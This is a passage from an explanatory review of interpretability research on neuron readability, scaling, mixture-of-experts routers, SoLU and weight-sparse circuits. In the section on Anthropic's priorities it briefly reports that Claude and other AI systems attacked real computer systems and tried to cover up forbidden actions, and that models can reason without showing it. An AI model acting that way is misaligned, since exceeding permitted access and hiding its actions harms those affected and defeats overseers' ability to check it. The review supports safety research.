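Looking mainly at strong activations affects the comparison with Bricken and colleagues, whose rater saw examples from the whole range, more than the comparison with Bills and colleagues, who also based their descriptions on the strongest activations. But Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by how well they predicted activation strengths, so a description that identified a neuron's main job could still score badly.

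The model studied also affects the results, especially the tiny one that Bricken and colleagues used, though it's hard to say how much. Even among modern models, Liu and colleagues found about twice as many senses per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B as in Gemma-2-2B or Qwen3-4B. Newer and larger models don't always have cleaner neurons, since Bills and colleagues' scores fell steeply as model size increased.

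The change in what counts as a meaning probably explains more of the gap than any of these. In 2023, a neuron that fires for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" would have been hard to cover with a short description. Cammarata would count it as one job with offshoots, and Tigges and colleagues would count it as one mode if the same circuit handled all three. They say their claim is not "that every neuron means one thing". The new definition is arguably closer to what researchers need when they trace a computation, but the percentages don't measure how much more readable neurons have become.

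Researchers could measure each factor by running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 procedure on Qwen3-32B, with random directions as a control for both. If the new audit found one main job for 80% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, the difference between the models would explain little of the change. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

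## Does reading neurons scale to large models?

Qwen3-32B, the model behind the 90% estimate, is much smaller than the largest current models. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters (learned weights), including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But a larger model has more neurons, so one output could depend on more of them than anyone can follow. Even good descriptions of every neuron might not be enough to understand the model.

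### Do single neurons get cleaner with size?

There are reasons to expect neurons to be easier to read in larger models trained on more data. A larger network has more units, so unrelated features are less likely to have to share one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested both ideas on nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

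They used Borowski and colleagues' task. People saw 18 example images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit.

When the example images were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks weren't statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. A network's accuracy as a classifier, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, was unrelated to how readable its units were. More training data also made no difference on average, but it seemed to change where the readable units were. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were clearly easier to read than those in early layers. This pattern was much weaker in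 the same designs trained on less data.

The 80% figure applies only to the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply, and with optimised example images they fell close to chance. Units that people read well at the extremes weren't reliably readable at these less extreme activations.

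These results seem to conflict with Cammarata's. He found that newer design features made nearly all of InceptionV1's last layer readable, while ConvNeXt and ViT, which also have features that help deep layers learn, were no more readable than GoogLeNet. The choice of units may partly explain the difference. In several networks, Zimmermann and colleagues included the outputs of skip connections, which are running sums like a transformer's residual stream, so there is less reason to expect them to be readable. That can't explain the result for ViT, where they sampled only from the MLP layers. The raters also differed greatly, since Cammarata has studied these networks for years and can check a neuron's connections, whereas the participants had only 18 images.

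Cammarata's experiment is better designed to isolate the effect of size, because he compared versions of one architecture across a 300-fold range of sizes. Zimmermann and colleagues covered a 13-fold range and had to compare different architectures. But they used independent raters and a fixed test, and it would be useful to see how those raters score Cammarata's networks.

The evidence from language models is mixed too. Scores for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons fell steeply as models grew, but Gurnee and colleagues needed fewer neurons per property in larger models, on average. By Shabalin and Piotrowski's stricter measure, copies of neurons accounted for only a slightly larger share of transcoder activations in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 3 1B. As inneratom-ai points out, all the sparsity figures that Tigges and colleagues published come from a single model, so they can't show a trend with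 model size.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

To look for a trend with model size, inneratom-ai ran a version of Tigges and colleagues' loss test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The original test fixed how many activations to keep and measured the rise in loss. The new version fixed the rise at the original figure of 2.9% and measured the share of neurons that each model had to keep on each token.

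In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to about 1.33 million, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose in the other three families.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
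|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the models did, but it is already far too large for a person to read through. Someone who spent five seconds on each of 286,000 descriptions would need almost 400 hours to read those for one token. Factors other than model size also affect the number, since the smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the largest OLMo model.

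These counts are probably too high. The test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always the ones with the largest effects, because neurons' output vectors differ in length. Choosing neurons by their effect on the output might therefore require fewer of them.

The fixed percentage also sets a stricter standard for larger models, because they have lower losses. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one, so the typical probability of the right token can fall by 8.3% in the small model but only 5.6% in the large one. This could explain some of the growth in the table. It seems unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase, but inneratom-ai could check by allowing every model the same absolute rise in loss.

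Reproducing a whole prediction takes much more than explaining one choice. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain why Llama 3.1 8B prefers *are* to *is* after a plural subject. Keeping the loss nearly unchanged also requires preserving everything else that affects the next token, including the topic, the style and the spelling of any half-finished word. For a narrow question, a few hundred neurons may be enough even in a large model. Researchers could test this by tracing the same agreement circuit in every Gemma 3 model and checking whether it grows with model size.

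The larger number matters more to someone who wants to rule something out. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model had any reason for its advice other than the one it gave. A circuit of 200 neurons can't settle that, because the other reason might lie among the neurons the auditor left out.

### How much of the cleanness comes from the router?

inneratom-ai also found this growth between two mixture-of-experts models from the Granite family, although such models can add experts without using more of them on each token. The model that uses 800 million of its parameters on each token needed more neurons per token than the one that uses 400 million, mostly because it has more layers.

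The router also complicates any claim that neurons get cleaner with size. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai traced much of the neurons' apparent selectivity to how the router sorts tokens. Selectivity was measured by how few distinct tokens a neuron's strongest activations fall on. An expert's neurons can score well on this measure without having learned anything specific. For example, if a router sends one expert mostly digits and percentage signs, even a random mixture of that expert's neurons would have its strongest activations on a handful of tokens, because the expert receives little else.

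Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, so anyone comparing them with small dense models could easily mistake an effect of the router for an effect of size.

inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked for this effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues used. If its neurons turned out to be just as selective on tokens from outside their own experts, the objection would not apply to that model.

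### Describing every neuron

The cost of describing every neuron in a model is no longer a serious obstacle. OpenAI's database covers every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and Transluce's covers every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At Transluce's price of about 4.6 cents per neuron, describing the Llama model would cost about $21,000. Describing the largest Gemma 3 model would cost about $61,000 at the same price, although a larger model also costs more to run.

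Human judgement is far more expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or around $3.60 per unit. The tests would only measure how readable the units are and wouldn't produce descriptions of them.

Cammarata wants AI agents to go further than these databases by running experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people couldn't manage. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write their descriptions and have published an online atlas of neurons. Using agents is a good answer to the objection that a large model has too many neurons for anyone to study, but a weaker answer to the objection that studying them one at a time leaves most of the model unexplained.

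Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, made that second kind of objection after Cammarata's essay appeared. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

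It isn't obvious what the 0.01% is a percentage of, but it makes more sense as the share of a model's behaviour that researchers could reproduce from their explanations alone than as the share of its neurons that have a reasonable description. If it were the share of neurons, it would be far too low for any model with a full database.

Researchers could measure that by replacing every neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. Tigges and colleagues did this for single neurons and recovered 73% of the recoverable damage, but errors can build up when the simulation covers the whole model. If each of 60 layers kept 95% of what the next one used, and the losses compounded, only about 5% would be left at the end. Real errors might partly cancel out, or grow faster than this. Gao and colleagues' result on GPT-4 is a reason for caution. Replacing the residual stream at just one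 point with their SAE's output made the model about as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

### What the descriptions leave out

A list of neurons also leaves out how they work together. The largest Gemma 3 model has almost 900 billion pairs of neurons. Most pairs probably matter very little, but a list of descriptions doesn't show which ones matter. In the addition circuit that Feucht and colleagues found, a correct description of each neuron would mention sums that repeat with some period, but someone would still have to notice that the neurons together encode the sum as angles on several circles. The list also omits the attention blocks, which determine what information reaches each token.

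Cammarata accepts some of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He calls his retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands, and it is tiny compared with a current language model.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University was more dismissive, telling MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fair at the time but became weaker three weeks later, when Tigges and colleagues published their experiments. The second is harder to answer. Readable neurons let researchers start without training a second model, but they don't reduce the number of parts or the interactions between them.

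Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. His team had already given up on reverse-engineering whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes their move to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Evidence that a complete account may be slightly easier to reach matters less to a team that no longer aims for one.

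### Testing descriptions on unusual text

One of the original reasons for reverse-engineering models was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. The call by testingthewaters to test descriptions on unfamiliar text goes back to this aim.

One proposed test is to invent a small random world with a hidden state, give the model a list of recent observations, and ask it to predict the next one. Suppose the active neurons have descriptions such as "lists of symbols" and "repeated patterns". Even if these descriptions were accurate enough for a judge to predict when each neuron fires, they wouldn't reveal what the model had worked out about the hidden state. This kind of test probably matters more for larger models, which tend to be better at learning new rules from a prompt.

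testingthewaters also suggests system prompts (the instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and the documents that companies use to shape a model's character. Such texts may have been rare in the material that researchers used to describe the neurons, even though developers gave them special weight in training. A neuron's main job, counted over ordinary text, might then not be its most important one.

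Most of this work also uses open models. testingthewaters points out that we don't know whether the methods would work on proprietary models, whose architectures aren't public. The concern is fair, particularly for the largest models, because outside researchers can't examine the internals of the leading ones.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has largely moved to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

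This is some evidence that understanding a whole model is hard, but weak evidence about neurons, because the team had mostly worked with learned features and many of its difficulties may have come from SAEs and transcoders. Lindsey also gives reasons that have more to do with urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to find out why. A team could reasonably postpone a complete account for these reasons even if it believed one was possible.

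Investigations of this kind can succeed without explaining every neuron. To compare finetuned models with their originals, Shone and Dunlap only had to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Descriptions of the original model's neurons should therefore remain largely valid for its finetuned versions, so the cost of building a whole-model database would serve more than one model. The hardest case for such a database would be a behaviour that comes from a new combination of neurons, each of which still matches its description.

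## Can a model be trained so that its neurons are easier to read?

Most work so far tries to improve the tools for reading a finished model. Researchers can also change a model's design or training so that its features are more likely to correspond to individual neurons. But if models represent several features with one neuron because this helps them predict text, a model that can't do this should predict text less accurately.

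### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinearity in the MLP layer. Ordinary nonlinearities act on each neuron separately, but their function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

where xᵢ is the weighted sum that enters neuron i. The fraction is close to 1 if this sum is far above all the others, and small if many neurons have similar sums. Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature with a neuron to itself might give inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). An equally strong feature spread over all four neurons would give (2, 2, 2, 2), which SoLU shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The vector's length falls from 4 to 1, so training should favour features that have their own neurons.

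With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to read, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. With a normalising step added after SoLU, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

Raters examined each neuron for a minute or two without knowing which model it came from, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. The raters saw only 60 neurons from each model, so this gap could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer to recognise.

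The researchers also worried that SoLU had only hidden some features. The normalising step rescales the whole layer's output, so it can enlarge a feature spread across many neurons that SoLU has shrunk. Such features could survive as weak activations, which the raters never saw. One neuron responded to *left* and *right*, and its weak activations fell on unrelated text much more often after the normalising step than before. The check was informal, but the researchers had the same impression of other neurons.

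The model's performance recovered once it could store spread-out features again, which they took as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But they had added the step to make training easier, and it may have helped partly for that reason.

In a later note, the researchers were more pessimistic about their rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when a model's design encourages strong activations to have a single meaning. The problem may affect the 2026 audits less, because they also relied mostly on strong activations but studied models without this design.

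### More neurons in toy models

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used small networks in which they knew every feature. In their main task, a network had to recover 512 invented features from 64 numbers, using a layer of ReLU neurons. They presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for over 99.9% of its total activation.

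Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons that reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending only on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The monosemantic neurons had negative constants, which probably helped them ignore weak interference. When the researchers started training with all the constants near −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with no increase in loss.

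Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. The networks that started with negative constants had slightly lower losses than the more polysemantic ones when the layer had more than 512 neurons, enough for one per feature, and slightly higher losses when it had 256 to 512. It isn't clear which case applies to language models.

Wider layers also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving neurons fewer connections, chosen at random before training. The loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation.

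### Forcing most weights to zero

Sparse connections may work better if training determines which ones remain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

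A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons or coordinates would use up the limited number of nonzero weights, so training should discourage it. Limiting the connections also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would fill the weight matrices with nonzero numbers.

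Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens.

1. Give each node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual-stream coordinate.
2. Freeze every switched-off node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Train the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes that stay on.
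4. Find the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer, and count the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well, when compared at the same task loss. Freezing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary.

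### Closing a quotation mark

One task is to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main parts are two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10.

Neuron 985 is positive on any opening quotation mark, single or double. Neuron 460 is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies "values" mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. Here neuron 985 supplies the key and neuron 460 the value. At the end of the string, the head therefore copies mostly from the opening mark. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

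The main components have 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit without starting from the task. They also checked its nodes on ordinary training text and found that some had exactly one meaning but others didn't.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average, 0.05, as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence for their explanation because the full model made the mistake, not just the pruned circuit. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao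 and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues found that leaving fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and in harder tasks many concepts were still spread over several nodes.

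Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect these models will never be as efficient as dense ones, which rules out using the method to train frontier models. A short post about the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says the team accepts the downside of having to train a special model because the circuits are so clean.

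One way to avoid the extra training compute is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also mentions the option of finding ways to train readable models with less compute.

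### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

A search for the smallest circuit that can do a task may find one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026) tested for this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they could be misleading.

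Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori's task required the word *when* after sentences about a woman and *is* after sentences about a man, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the required word a typical probability of over 95%. Choosing the correct pronoun, *he* or *she*, took about ten nodes.

A circuit could also omit a step that the model uses. For example, one attention head in the full model found the name in the sentence. In a pruned circuit, the same head still worked even though it gave every token equal attention, because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names.

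Some nodes changed meaning when the model was pruned. One had positive activations on male names in the full model but negative activations on female names in the pruned one, so a description based on the pruned model would have been wrong for the full model.

Finally, circuits could follow a different rule from the full model. Drori pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", which always had one male and one female name. On these sentences, a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in those cases, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of those 77 almost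 always chose the wrong pronoun when the names had the same gender.

Drori set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero made the circuits smaller, but Drori thinks averages might have made them more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which researchers replace unused nodes' activations with values from other text. As Drori says, the criticism applies to the pruning method. It doesn't show that weight-sparse models are hard to read, or undermine the bracket example, where the explanation predicted a mistake by the full model.

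A reply to Drori's post explains how pruning can produce almost any result. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score for *is* and another subtracts 3. The two cancel in the full model, but a circuit that drops only the second node favours *is*. The reply suggests letting an adversary choose which of the unused nodes to switch off, so that a circuit can't succeed only because a convenient combination of nodes was removed.

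The reply's writer suspected that recent work on neuron circuits has the same problem, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues' circuits may be less vulnerable, because the researchers ranked neurons by attribution scores instead of searching for the combination with the lowest loss.

### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights in the full model, without pruning it. They set a weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if the tokens it matched accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text.

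In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed repeated tests on new text. The fairest comparison is between Drori's sparse model, where 9.6% passed, and a dense model with the same design and training text, where 1.5% passed.

The rules could mention only nearby tokens, so some of the remaining weights may have meanings the rules couldn't express. Low scores for a dense model's weights also don't show that its neurons are hard to read, because a neuron with thousands of input weights can have a clear meaning even if no single weight has much effect.

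### Does readability have to cost capability?

If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B is roughly right, ordinary training already produces many readable neurons without sacrificing capability. His retrained InceptionV1 became more readable with design features that help deep networks learn. SoLU with the normalising step also made strong activations cleaner, with almost no loss of performance. Performance dropped substantially only without that step, when SoLU also suppressed features spread over many neurons.

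Weight-sparse training takes a lot of compute because it also makes the connections between neurons sparse. In an ordinary model, even a circuit with relatively few neurons can have far too many connections to follow, as Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement.

There is some evidence that sparser computation doesn't have to make a model worse. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of neurons that have no nonlinearity. A gating network picks a few of these neurons for each token, and the largest models used less than 0.1% of the layers' weights at a time. These models predicted text better than dense models trained with the same amount of computing, and adding a nonlinearity to the neurons made the predictions worse.

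Schug studied readability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The gating network selected similar neurons for *dog* and for other animals. This shows some pattern in which neurons work together, though part of it may come from the gating, as with the router in mixture-of-experts models. This result doesn't show that single neurons became easier to read, because Schug didn't compare them with those in an ordinary model.
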